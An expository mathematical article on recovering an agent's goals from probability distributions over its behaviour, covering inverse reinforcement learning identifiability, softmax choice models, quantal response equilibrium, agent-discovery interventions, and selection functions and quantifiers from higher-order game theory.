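# Recovering Goals from Probability Distributions over Behaviour

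## Inferring a goal from behaviour as an inverse problem

Recovering a goal from behaviour means reasoning backwards from what a system does, and how often, to what it is trying to bring about. Economists reason this way when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. In machine learning, the task of finding the objective behind an agent's actions in some environment is called inverse reinforcement learning. The evidence often comes as probabilities, since few systems do the same thing every time. The difficulty is that many different goals can produce the same probabilities.

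Suppose a system repeatedly comes to the same junction and goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. It may want to be on the left and go right by mistake one time in five. It may want to go each way in exactly these proportions. It may have no preference at all, only a habit of turning left, or it may want to be on the right and steer very badly. All four explanations are consistent with these probabilities, and watching the system another million times would only give a more precise estimate of them.

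To choose among the stories, we need a rule that goes from goals to behaviour. The pair (0.8, 0.2) is a behaviour distribution, which gives the probability of each action the system can take. If the system meets several situations, its policy gives these probabilities for each situation. A goal is usually written as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system wants more. The rule we need is a forward map, which assigns to each candidate goal the behaviour that a system with that goal would produce. Inferring the goal is an inverse problem because we have the map's output, the behaviour, and are looking for its input, the goal.

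Skalse and Abate (2024) set the problem up this way in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They represent goals as reward functions, which score every step an agent takes, and call the forward map from reward functions to policies a "behavioural model". The input could also be another representation of a goal, such as a selection function, which takes a description of what each option leads to and picks an option. The same questions about the map apply whichever input is used.

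### When the map runs backwards and when it does not

Suppose there are only three candidate goals, and the system's probability of going left at the junction can only be 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Here are two possible forward maps.

| Goal | Forward map A | Forward map B |
|---|---|---|
| Be on the left | left 0.8, right 0.2 | left 0.8, right 0.2 |
| Be on the right | left 0.2, right 0.8 | left 0.2, right 0.8 |
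| No preference (both sides have equal utility) | left 0.5, right 0.5 | left 0.8, right 0.2 |

A and B differ in one cell. A system without a preference tosses a fair coin under A and turns left by habit under B.

Map A is injective, meaning it never sends two different goals to the same behaviour, and surjective, meaning it reaches every possible behaviour. Map B is neither, because two goals lead to 0.8/0.2 and no goal leads to the even split. The fibre of a behaviour is the set of all goals that the map sends to it, so under B the fibre of 0.8/0.2 contains "be on the left" and "no preference", while the fibre of 0.5/0.5 is empty. With three goals and three behaviours, a map is injective exactly when it is surjective, but in general a map can have one property without the other. Removing "no preference" from the list of goals makes B injective, though it still misses the even split. Removing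 the even split from the list of possible behaviours instead makes B surjective, though it is still not injective.

If the map from goals to behaviour is not injective, behaviour identifies the goal only up to a fibre, the set of goals that produce the same behaviour. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, more data of the same kind does not help, since two reward functions that induce the same behaviour stay indistinguishable even with infinitely many demonstrations. Processing the data does not help either, because anything computed from the behaviour inherits the ambiguity. For example, reducing 0.8/0.2 to "mostly left" may make more goals indistinguishable, but it cannot separate goals that produce the same probabilities.

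Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred goal will be used. Suppose map B is correct and a caretaker has to close one of the two exits. Closing the right exit is considerate if the system wants to be on the left and harmless if it has no preference, so the caretaker can act without knowing which goal it has. But if keeping the left exit open costs money, the two goals call for different decisions. Under the condition given by Skalse and colleagues, a use of the inferred goal tolerates the ambiguity exactly when all goals within a fibre lead to the same answer for that use.

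If a map is not surjective, some behaviours refute the claim that the system has a given kind of goal and pursues it in the way the map assumes. For example, a map might send every goal to a deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing in the same situation. No goal then produces the 0.8/0.2 system's behaviour, and Skalse and Abate point out that it is undetermined what a learning algorithm built on such a map will do with this data. An observer can still keep the claim about the goal and change the map to allow for slips, as most of the literature does.

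A wrong map may not produce such a warning. Suppose a system has no preference and behaves as in map B, while the observer assumes map A. The observer sees 0.8/0.2, looks up the one goal in that distribution's fibre, and concludes, with nothing in the data to contradict it, that the system wants to be on the left.

Surjectivity is only partly helpful for attributing goals. If every behaviour has some goal behind it, the claim that a system has some goal is true whatever the system does, and so is uninformative without further assumptions. A similar problem arose in experimental economics with quantal response equilibrium, a model of games in which random errors shift the payoff of every option and each player then takes the option that looks best. The model had often fit laboratory data very well. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*,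 proved that it can fit any distribution of play in any finite game, provided every option has a probability above zero. They take the payoffs as given and choose only the errors, which must average zero and be either independent across options or identically distributed for all of them.

Their construction is short enough to run on the junction:

- Let the right exit be worth 1 more than the left, so that by assumption the system wants to go right.
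- Let the error on the right exit always be zero.
- Let the error on the left exit be +1.5 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2, which averages to zero.

When the error is +1.5, which happens 80% of the time, left looks better by half a unit and the system goes left. A system that wants to go right has therefore produced the original numbers, with errors that average zero. Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game, however many times people play it, is uninformative without strong restrictions on the errors. They do not count this against the model, but anyone who wants to learn something from the fit has to choose a form for the noise beforehand.

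### The softmax rule

The standard commitment is the softmax rule. If option $a$ has utility $u(a)$, the system picks it with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(u(a)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(u(b)/T)}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $T$ is a positive number, the temperature, which sets how noisy choice is. Give the left exit a utility of 1 and the right exit a utility of 0. At temperature 2 the system goes left with probability 0.62, at temperature 1 with 0.73, at 0.5 with 0.88, and at 0.1 almost always. Raising the temperature without limit brings it towards a coin toss. Better options win more often, and an expensive mistake is rarer than a cheap one, which is what makes the rule a plausible first model of a chooser who errs.

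Economists call it the logit rule, and it follows from the error model above if the errors are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve. In reinforcement learning, an agent that follows it is called "Boltzmann-rational". Many authors write the rule with $\beta = 1/T$ in place of the temperature $T$. Skalse and colleagues call β the inverse temperature, but Skalse and Abate use the same β and call it a temperature, so readers have to check whether a larger value means more or less random behaviour.

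Under the softmax rule, the claim that a system has a goal can again be false. The rule gives every option a probability above zero for any utilities and any positive temperature, so it cannot describe a system that never goes right. The rule is much more restrictive when the utilities are known. With three exits, the possible distributions fill a two-dimensional area, but varying the temperature produces only a single curve within it. If the utilities are also unknown, inferring them requires inverting the rule, and what this recovers depends on what is already known about the temperature.

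### One distribution, a policy, or an experiment

The other way to learn more from behaviour is to observe more of it. Haile and colleagues suggest comparing play across related games, with assumptions about how the errors may change between games. The junction example has so far used a single distribution. A policy would be a richer record, with a distribution for each situation.

Suppose the system goes left with probability 0.8 by day and 0.3 by night. Any proposed goal must now explain both probabilities, so a plain habit of turning left no longer fits, but a habit with a separate rule for night still does. If food has always been on the left by day and on the right by night, "it wants the food" and "it turns left by day and right by night" may predict the same policy.

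Separating those two requires moving the food, which is an intervention on what the actions lead to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such interventions to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a strip of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. A mouse that always chooses right will still end up on the left in a quarter of the trials, so outcomes can vary even when the mouse's choice does not. If the probability of cheese on the right changes to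 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and finds out about the change will start to choose left.

Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who only checks behaviour against an objective might still conclude that the rock has that objective.

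The condition that the mouse finds out is important. If someone swaps a heater for a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent under this definition. Its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning between the training process, which adapts to a changed environment, and the frozen policy it produces, which in general does not. A failure to adapt is therefore hard to interpret, because the system may have no goal of the supposed kind, or it may never have had a chance to learn that anything changed.

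The result of an experiment cannot in general be worked out from ordinary observation, according to Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, the goal is known from the start. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise an average outcome score, which also depends on the patient's blood pressure. They give two models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are related. Both models assign the same probabilities to everything an observer could record under either treatment, and in both, treatment 1 scores 0.6 on average and treatment 0 scores 0.4. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 0 scores 0.2, while in the other, treatment 0 scores 0.8 and treatment 1 scores 0.4. The observer cannot tell which treatment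 the AI will now choose, even knowing its goal, because the record doesn't show which model the AI acts on.

The record still narrows the possibilities: before any observation, the advantage of treatment 1 under the new drug could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and with the data it must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. In more favourable cases, the same kind of bound rules out a decision altogether. But a goal predicts behaviour in new circumstances only together with beliefs about what actions lead to, so some formal approaches attribute goals and beliefs as a pair.

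### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work on when it is right to say that a system has a goal draws on the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes in *True Believers* (1981). One can predict an object's behaviour from its physical make-up or, as people do with alarm clocks, from what its maker designed it to do. To take the intentional stance is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those wants in the light of those beliefs. Attributing beliefs and wants to the object is justified when this yields many reliably correct predictions. Dennett holds that any system that passes this test is a believer in the fullest sense, with no further inner fact required. He also accepts using the stance for simple cases, such as when an electrician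 explained to him how to protect a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best one.

By this standard, a single distribution gives very little support for attributing a goal. Saying that an agent wants to go left and errs one time in five gives the same forecast for the junction as saying that it goes left 80% of the time. Attributing a goal becomes more useful when circumstances change. In explaining Dennett's view, Bellot and colleagues discuss a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description lets people anticipate what bears might do as the climate warms.

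Researchers have since made the idea quantitative, for example by scoring how well candidate utility functions predict what a system does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reviews this work and cautions that purely behavioural measures have weaknesses. Predictive success also does not determine a unique attribution. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. It also questions whether one can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by asking if their behaviour is optimal for some task.

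## From expected values to selection functions

A goal can be a utility function, but it can also be a rule that turns facts about consequences into a choice. A widely discussed proposal in agent foundations, the field that looks for mathematical descriptions of agents, identifies agency with rules of this kind and gives it the type (A → B) → A.

A function's type describes what it takes in and what it returns. Here A is a set of actions and B is a set of outcomes, so we can picture a function of type A → B as a table listing the outcome of every action. A function of type (A → B) → A takes a whole table and returns one action. This matches the ordinary idea of doing something on purpose, where the action happens because of what it would lead to.

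The standard example is argmax, which takes a table of numerical payoffs and returns an option with the highest payoff. If the left exit at the junction has a payoff of 1 and the right exit has a payoff of 0, argmax returns left. If the payoffs are swapped, it returns right. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, fits the type more loosely. The gradient is a kind of table of how much each small change to the network would change its score, and gradient descent takes this table and returns a small change to the network.

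But a function that returns "left" for every table has the same type, even though nothing in the table affects its result. Habitual behaviour can fit this type as well as purposeful behaviour can, so the fit is not by itself evidence of a goal.

Logicians and computer scientists were already studying these functions under another name. *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction* (Escardó and Oliva, 2009) calls a function of type (X → R) → X a selection function, where X is the set of options and R is the set of values an option can have. In a shop example from *An amazingly versatile functional* (Escardó, 2011), X is the set of goods, R is the set of prices, and a table $p$ lists the price of each good. A selection function $\varepsilon$ takes this table and returns a cheapest good.

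### What a selection function obtains

A function that finds the shop's lowest price takes the same table as input but returns a price instead of a good, so its type is (X → R) → R. Escardó and Oliva call a function of this type a quantifier. The functions that return the highest, lowest and average payoff are all quantifiers. The name comes from logic. If the only values are true and false, a table is a property that each option has or lacks. "Every option has it" and "some option has it" both turn that property into true or false.

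The price of a cheapest good is the lowest price in the shop. In symbols, with $\varphi$ for the quantifier,

$$\varphi(p) = p(\varepsilon(p)).$$

The selection function picks the option $\varepsilon(p)$, whose value in the table is $p(\varepsilon(p))$. The same formula turns any selection function into a quantifier. This gives a map from ways of choosing to records of what each one obtains, and we can ask whether the map is injective and surjective. Predicting what a system will obtain can be much easier than predicting how it will obtain it. For example, someone watching a chess champion play a beginner can predict the result without being able to predict the moves.

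A quantifier $\varphi$ is attainable if it comes from some selection function. With ordinary sets, $\varphi$ is attainable exactly when $\varphi(p)$ is one of the values in $p$ for every table $p$. If $\varphi$ comes from $\varepsilon$, then $\varphi(p)$ is the value of the option $\varepsilon(p)$, so it appears in the table. Conversely, if $\varphi(p)$ always appears in the table, then choosing an option with that value from each table gives the required selection function. Escardó and Oliva note that this step amounts to the axiom of choice, which matters only when there are infinitely many tables.

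"Every option has the property" passes this test, because we can pick an option that lacks the property if there is one, and any option otherwise. Logicians know this as the drinker paradox: every pub contains a person such that everybody drinks exactly if that person drinks. Hedges (2014) points out in *Monad Transformers for Backtracking Search* that a quantifier that returns the same value for every table fails, because some tables don't contain that value. An economic example is someone who accepts nothing less than a million dollars when no move leads to that much. In *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014) call a quantifier realistic if its standard is never impossible to meet in this way. They prove that a quantifier that always counts some outcome as good is realistic exactly when it is attainable.

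### The smallest case

The map fails both tests even with only two options and two outcomes. If each exit at the junction yields either 0 or 1, there are four possible payoff tables. A selection function picks left or right for each table, and a quantifier returns 0 or 1 for each table, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of each.

If both exits pay 0, the only value to be had is 0, and if both pay 1, the only value is 1. An attainable quantifier has no freedom on these two tables. On the two mixed tables it can return either value, so four quantifiers are attainable:

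| Payoffs (left, right) | Highest payoff | Lowest payoff | Payoff on the left | Payoff on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system that seeks payoffs of 1 produces the "highest payoff" column, and one that avoids them produces the "lowest payoff" column. Systems that always take the same exit produce the remaining two columns. No system produces any of the other 12 quantifiers, so the map is not surjective.

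The map is not injective either. In two of the tables, both exits have the same value, so the system gets that value whichever exit it chooses. With two possible choices for each of these tables, every attainable quantifier comes from 2 × 2 = 4 selection functions, and the four attainable quantifiers together account for all 16 selection functions.

The map reaches a much smaller share of the quantifiers with a third possible payoff. There are then 9 tables, 512 selection functions and 19,683 quantifiers. Only 64 of the quantifiers are attainable, each from 8 selection functions.

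A quantifier leaves out how a system chooses among options of equal value. Similar information can be lost when describing programs. *Smart Choices and the Selection Monad* (Abadi and Plotkin, 2020) studies languages in which the programmer marks where a choice occurs and what counts as a reward or penalty, and the software makes the choice. In a program that searches a sorted list, for example, the software might decide where to split the list, with a penalty for each further split. For their language without probabilities, Abadi and Plotkin prove that observing only the rewards cannot distinguish programs that have the same best reward but different results. Observing only the results distinguishes the same programs as observing both results and rewards. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) implements a design based on selection functions as a Haskell library.

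### When ties matter

Ties can matter even though the system gets the same value either way, because some goals concern the choice itself. Hedges and colleagues consider a beauty contest in which some judges only care about voting for the winner. The options and the outcomes are both contestants, and $p(x)$ is the contestant who wins if the judge votes for $x$, so a vote for $x$ is acceptable if $p(x) = x$. Several votes may be acceptable, so they let a selection function return a set of options.

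Suppose there are three judges, the first two have voted for Anna, and the third wants to vote for the winner. Anna wins whatever the third judge does, so only a vote for Anna satisfies that judge. The corresponding quantifier records only that a win for Anna is a good outcome. Every vote leads to that outcome, so if we use the quantifier to work out which votes are acceptable, a vote for Bea is as good as a vote for Anna, and the judge's goal is lost. Hedges and colleagues prove that going from a selection function to its quantifier and back never removes an acceptable option and may add some. A utility function over winners would also lose the judge's goal, unless we redefined the outcomes to include the judge's own vote.

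Higher-order game theory studies games between players like this judge, where each player's selection function defines what is rational for that player. Ordinary game theory is the special case where every player uses argmax. In other cases, one player might accept any option whose payoff exceeds a threshold, and another might accept a fixed set of options regardless of their outcomes.

Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, study games in which such players move in turn. If every selection function returns a single move, the first player can work out how the second would respond to each opening and choose from the resulting table. This method, called backward induction, is a standard way of finding an equilibrium, but ties complicate it.

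Suppose the first player can stop and get 0, or continue and let an indifferent second player choose whether she gets 1 or −1. It makes sense for her to continue if she expects 1 and to stop if she expects −1. But if we summarise the second player's possible responses by the highest value they can give her, only continuing looks sensible. Bolt and colleagues show that no set-valued selection function computes all the equilibrium plays of such sequential games.

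### A distribution as a quantifier

The 0.8/0.2 system does not return one option per table, so it isn't a selection function of the kind described so far. Its distribution does fit the scheme as a quantifier, which takes a table and returns the expected payoff:

$$E(p) = 0.8\,p(\text{left}) + 0.2\,p(\text{right}).$$

Escardó and Oliva give integrals, the continuous version of such averages, among their first examples of quantifiers. We can recover the whole distribution from its quantifier. To find an option's probability, we use its indicator function, which assigns a payoff of 1 to that option and 0 to all others, and take the expected payoff. For example, if left has payoff 1 and right has payoff 0, the expected payoff is 0.8, which is the probability of left.

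On a finite set of options, a quantifier with real payoffs is an expected value exactly when it has these properties:

- It is linear, so doubling every payoff doubles the result, and adding two tables together adds their results.
- It is monotone, so raising payoffs never lowers the result.
- It returns $c$ for a table in which every option pays $c$.

Expected values have all three properties. The converse holds because any table is a sum of indicator functions, each multiplied by the payoff of its option. By linearity, the quantifier's value on the table is a weighted sum of the payoffs, where the weights are the quantifier's values on the indicator functions. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and the last property makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities.

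When left has a payoff of 1 and right has a payoff of 0, the system's expected payoff is 0.8. A selection function can only obtain 0 or 1 from this table, so the quantifier is not attainable. The same test applies to any distribution on a finite set. Each option's probability is the expected value of an indicator function, so if the quantifier is attainable, every probability must be 0 or 1. The distribution is then a point mass, which gives all the probability to one option.

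A point mass on the left is attainable, because always going left obtains the left exit's payoff. In the smallest case above, two of the four attainable quantifiers come from point masses. The other two, the highest and the lowest payoff, are not expected values because they are not linear. For example, the tables (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a highest payoff of 1, but so does their sum, (1, 1), where linearity would require 2. On a finite set, the only distributions whose expected values a deterministic system can obtain are point masses, and it obtains them by always choosing the same option, except that it may choose differently between equally good options.

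This depends on the options being separate. Suppose that instead of an exit, the system picks a place to stop along a corridor, anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the payoff changes continuously along the way. An indicator function jumps from 0 to 1, so it is no longer among the possible payoff tables. By the mean value theorem, every continuous payoff function on the corridor equals its average at some point:

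$$\int_0^1 p(x)\,dx = p(a) \quad \text{for some } a \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

For instance, if the payoff at position $x$ is $x^2$, the average payoff is 1/3. The system gets exactly that payoff by stopping at $x = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$, which illustrates that the quantifier "average over the corridor" is attainable.

The argument extends to any distribution over positions, since the expected payoff lies between the lowest and highest payoffs and a continuous function takes every value in between. For example, suppose the payoff equals the position, and a system stops at position 0 with probability 0.8 and at position 1 with probability 0.2. Its expected payoff is 0.2, the same as the payoff from always stopping at 0.2. A selection function that picks 0.2 therefore matches the system's average payoff but not its behaviour, since the system never stops there.

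Escardó notes that no general algorithm can calculate the right point from the payoff function. Each payoff function does have a suitable point, and Hedges uses the axiom of choice to pick one for each, which gives a selection function. Always taking the leftmost suitable point would also work.

### Seeking the average

The mean value theorem suggests a strange candidate for an agent, a system that goes to the leftmost place where the payoff is exactly average. Does this system have a goal?

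It responds to consequences. If the payoffs change, it generally stops somewhere else, so it meets the condition that Kenton and colleagues set for an agent.

However, the system has no preferred outcome. Suppose the payoff at position $x$ is $x^k$ for some positive number $k$. The available payoffs are all the numbers from 0 to 1, whatever $k$ is. The system ends up with the average, $1/(k+1)$, which is 1/2 when $k$ is 1, 1/3 when $k$ is 2, and nearly 1 when $k$ is very small. It therefore picks different payoffs from the same set as $k$ changes. A utility function over payoffs could explain this only by assigning the same utility to every payoff strictly between 0 and 1, and it then could not predict which of them the system takes.

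Hedges and colleagues call such a quantifier context-dependent, because it depends on how options lead to outcomes, not only on which outcomes are possible. They see the ability to represent context-dependent goals as an advantage of their framework. An example of such a goal is that of a diner who always wants a dish of average price and so pays more in expensive restaurants.

The average-seeker has a goal in this broad sense, but part of the goal comes from how we measure positions. If we stretched the scale so that the first half of the corridor covered most of the numbers from 0 to 1, the average would change, and so would the system's target, even though each place kept its payoff. The menu fixes what to average over for the diner, but in the corridor the distribution has to do this. Describing someone as an average-seeker therefore presupposes a distribution over options, which limits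 how much the description can explain about where that distribution came from.

### Does the failed map separate probability from agency?

One suggestion in the agent-foundations literature is that turning probability into agency may be unreliable or impossible. On this view, selection functions represent agency and expected values represent probability, so the map from selection functions to quantifiers turns agency into probability, and this map is not surjective.

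The map's lack of surjectivity does not settle this, because what matters is whether the map reaches the distributions. On the corridor, the map is still not surjective, since no selection function can obtain a payoff of 5 from every table, yet it reaches every distribution. On a finite set, it reaches only the point masses, because an average of several payoffs is usually not one of them. A system that wants to go left but slips one time in five also has an average payoff that no single exit provides, and it has a goal by assumption. An unattainable distribution therefore shows that the system cannot be described as a rule that picks exactly one option for each table, but it is not evidence that the system lacks a goal.

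If the options are themselves numbers, we can require the selection function to have the properties that characterise expected values on a finite set. The same suggestion includes the more precise conjecture that such a selection function always induces a quantifier with the same properties, which would make the quantifier a distribution.

The original statement requires the function to send every constant table to 1. No linear function can do this, because one that sends the constant table 1 to 1 has to send the constant table 2 to 2. The requirement has to be that the function sends a constant table with value $c$ to $c$.

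Even then, the conjecture is false. Let the options and the payoffs both be the real numbers, and let $\varepsilon(p) = p(1)$, so that the system looks up the payoff of option 1 and uses that number as its choice. This selection function is linear and monotone, and it returns $c$ when every option pays $c$. The quantifier it induces is

$$\varphi(p) = p(p(1)).$$

If $p(x) = x$, then $\varphi(p) = 1$. Doubling the payoffs gives $p(x) = 2x$, and the result is $p(2) = 4$, whereas linearity would require 2, so the quantifier is not linear. It is not monotone either. For $p(x) = -x$, the result is $p(-1) = 1$. If we raise the negative payoffs to 0 and leave the others alone, then $p(1) = 0$ and the result drops to $p(0) = 0$.

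Restricting the selection functions that go into the map does not guarantee anything about the quantifiers that come out. The conjecture seemed safe because it only restricts an existing map, but the payoff table $p$ appears twice in $p(\varepsilon(p))$, once to make the choice and once to look up its payoff. The result can therefore be nonlinear even if the choice is linear.

### Randomised selection functions

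Letting a selection function return probabilities accommodates the 0.8/0.2 system better. A randomised selection function has type (X → R) → D(X), where D(X) is the set of probability distributions on X. Given a table of payoffs, it returns a distribution over options, as the softmax rule does.

Bolt and colleagues credit the general version of this idea to Escardó and Oliva. *The Herbrand Functional Interpretation of the Double Negation Shift* (2014) defines selection functions of type (X → R) → T(X), where T can be one of many constructions, including sets of options and distributions over them, as long as there is a suitable way to combine several values in R into one. For distributions over options with real payoffs, we combine the values by averaging. Abadi and Plotkin use selection functions with finite distributions for their language with probabilities. The induced quantifier is then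 the expected payoff under whichever distribution the function returns:

$$\varphi(p) = \sum_x \varepsilon(p)(x)\,p(x).$$

Here $\varepsilon(p)(x)$ is the probability of option $x$ when the payoffs are $p$.

Every distribution is now attainable. To obtain $E$, the expected value for the 0.8/0.2 system, we use the function that returns 0.8/0.2 for every payoff table. This works for any distribution on any set of options, for the uninteresting reason that the function never depends on the payoffs. More generally, on a finite set a quantifier becomes attainable exactly when its value always lies between the lowest and highest payoffs, because mixing the worst and best options can produce any average in between. As with quantal response equilibrium, we learn nothing about a system from being able to represent every distribution.

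Different randomised selection functions can still induce the same quantifier. Consider three exits that pay 3, 1 and 0. A system that takes each exit with probability 1/3 gets 4/3 on average. A system that takes the best exit with probability 4/9 and the worst with probability 5/9 also gets 4/3 on average. The second system could adjust its probabilities in every situation to match the first system's average. The two would then induce the same quantifier, even though only the second responds to the payoffs.

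Someone watching the junction sees how often the system takes each exit under the exits' actual payoffs. This is not a quantifier, which gives a value for every possible payoff table. A randomised selection function gives a distribution over exits for each payoff table, and the observer sees just one of those distributions.

The following table gives the probability of going left under three different selection functions.

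| Payoffs (left, right) | Habit of going left | Seeks a 1, with slips | Seeks a 1, with slips, but favours left in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the left exit always has a payoff of 1 and the right exit always has a payoff of 0, the observer sees only the third row, where all three functions agree. Swapping the payoffs distinguishes the habit from the other two. To tell those two apart, we need a situation where both exits have the same payoff. Recovering a selection function therefore requires observations under many payoff tables, no matter how precisely we know the distribution for one of them.

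The number of tables grows quickly. Three exits and three possible outcomes give 27 tables and, even without randomness, about 7.6 trillion selection functions. An observer who could test every table would record the whole function and have nothing left to infer. In practice, we need an assumption that connects the system's choices from different tables. If we assume that the system ranks the three outcomes and takes an exit with the best one, there are only 13 possible rankings, counting those with ties, and a few well-chosen tables will eliminate most of them. The inference therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the system has a ranking.

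It also matters what the values in the table stand for. If they are utilities, an experimenter has to know the system's preferences before varying the table. If they are physical outcomes, such as food on the left and water on the right, the experimenter can move them around and see what the system does. The system's preferences are then part of the selection function, where the experimenter can find them. Higher-order game theory makes this easy because the values do not have to be numbers.

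However, the relevant table is the one the system acts on. Suppose it believes the payoffs are $p$ when they are really $t$. It picks $\varepsilon(p)$, expecting $p(\varepsilon(p))$, but gets $t(\varepsilon(p))$. An observer who knows only the true payoffs would then record the choice under $t$ instead of $p$. One response is to describe an agent by two selection functions. The first picks a forecast of what each action leads to, given how well every possible forecast scores, and the second picks an action based on that forecast. The observer then has a second unknown function to recover.

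### Why a choice reveals little about payoffs

So far, we have treated the selection function as unknown. If we suppose instead that it is known, we can ask what we can infer about the payoffs from a choice. The proposal that agency has type (A → B) → A includes an argument that agency must lose information in going from payoffs to a choice.

The argument uses Lawvere's fixed point theorem, a general result about functions that take other functions as inputs. For ordinary sets, it implies that if there are at least two outcomes, any function from tables to actions must send two different tables to the same action. Suppose instead that the function sent every table to a different action. We could then build a new table that gives each of these actions a different outcome from the one it has in the table sent to it. Any remaining actions can have any outcome. The function must send the new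 table to some action too, but the new table's outcome for that action would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. For finite sets, counting is enough, because there are more tables than actions. The junction has four tables and only two exits, and ten actions with two possible outcomes make 1,024 tables.

A commenter on the proposal objected that the theorem only means that two different utility functions can have the same best action. The commenter added that calling this a loss of information overstates its significance, and that the theorem seems to have little use without a further application. This reading of the theorem is correct. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent misses anything about its situation or chooses badly. But it still matters to someone trying to infer payoffs from behaviour, because a single deterministic choice can't identify the payoffs in general,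 even if the selection function is known exactly.

The proposal is also meant to apply to games. When two agents interact, the first agent's action determines the second's payoffs, which determine the second's action, which in turn determines the first's payoffs. The idea is that this loop would be contradictory unless it lost information. But the loss that the theorem guarantees does not prevent contradictions. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and the first wants to match the second while the second wants to differ from the first. Both use argmax, which loses information because it maps four tables to two actions, but no pair of choices satisfies both players.

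If the players can randomise, one solution is for each to go left half of the time. Randomising also removes the basis for the original argument, because there are infinitely many distributions over two exits, so a randomised selection function can map each of the four payoff tables to a different distribution. Suppose a system goes left with probability 0.5 when neither exit pays, 0.2 when only the right one does, 0.8 when only the left one does, and 0.6 when both do. An observer who knew these probabilities could infer the payoffs from how often the system went left.

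## From choice frequencies to utilities

An observer who knows exactly how a system turns utilities into probabilities can try to undo that step and read the utilities off the choice frequencies. For the softmax rule this takes one line. When we divide the probability of one option by that of another, the sum over all the options cancels, and taking natural logarithms gives

$$u(a) - u(b) = T\,\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

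The system at the junction goes left four times as often as right, so at temperature 1 the left exit's utility is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the right exit's. At temperature 2, the same frequencies imply a difference of 2.77, because a noisier system needs a larger difference to choose left this often.

If the temperature $T$ is known, the choice probabilities determine the utilities up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every utility changes none of the differences, so it changes none of the probabilities. But if two utility functions differ by more than a constant, some difference $u(a) - u(b)$ is not the same for both, so they give different values for the ratio $P(a)/P(b)$. Every distribution $P$ without zeros comes from some utility function, because the softmax rule returns $P$ when $u(a) = T \log P(a)$.

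If the temperature is unknown, we can recover the proportions between utility differences but not their sizes. Suppose a system takes three exits with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Compared with the worst exit, the other two are worth 1.79 and 1.10 more at temperature 1, and 3.58 and 2.20 more at temperature 2. At both temperatures, the best exit's advantage is 1.63 times the middle one's. Two exits give only one difference, so there are no proportions to compare. From the 0.8/0.2 split, we can then infer only that left is better, and even that assumes the temperature is positive.

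If an option has probability zero, the formula gives an infinite utility difference. But an observer never sees a probability of zero, only an option that the system hasn't taken yet. Suppose the system has gone left 1,000 times in a row. If the probability of going right were 0.003, a run this long would have only about a 5% chance, so higher values are hard to believe. At temperature 1, this makes the left exit's utility at least 5.8 higher, but the data set no upper limit. Rare options are a problem even when the system sometimes takes them, because small changes in their probability have a large effect on the utility difference. At temperature 1, the difference changes by 2.3 if the system takes an option once in 1,000 trials instead of once in 100, as much as if it goes left 91% of the time instead of half the time.

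### When the noise follows another law

The softmax rule is a special case of the error model behind quantal response equilibrium, which adds a random error to each option's utility. Suppose the observer knows the joint distribution of the errors but not the utilities. Can the observer still infer the utilities from the choice probabilities?

*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) estimates preferences from decisions with long-term consequences, such as whether and when a couple chooses sterilisation. The usual method was to guess the preferences, work backwards from the end of life to find the best choice at every age, compare the result with the data, and start again with a new guess. This took an enormous amount of computing. Hotz and Miller instead estimate how often couples in the same situation choose each option and convert these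 frequencies directly into differences in value between the options, where an option's value includes the payoffs the couple expects later. They prove that this conversion is possible by showing that the map from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible.

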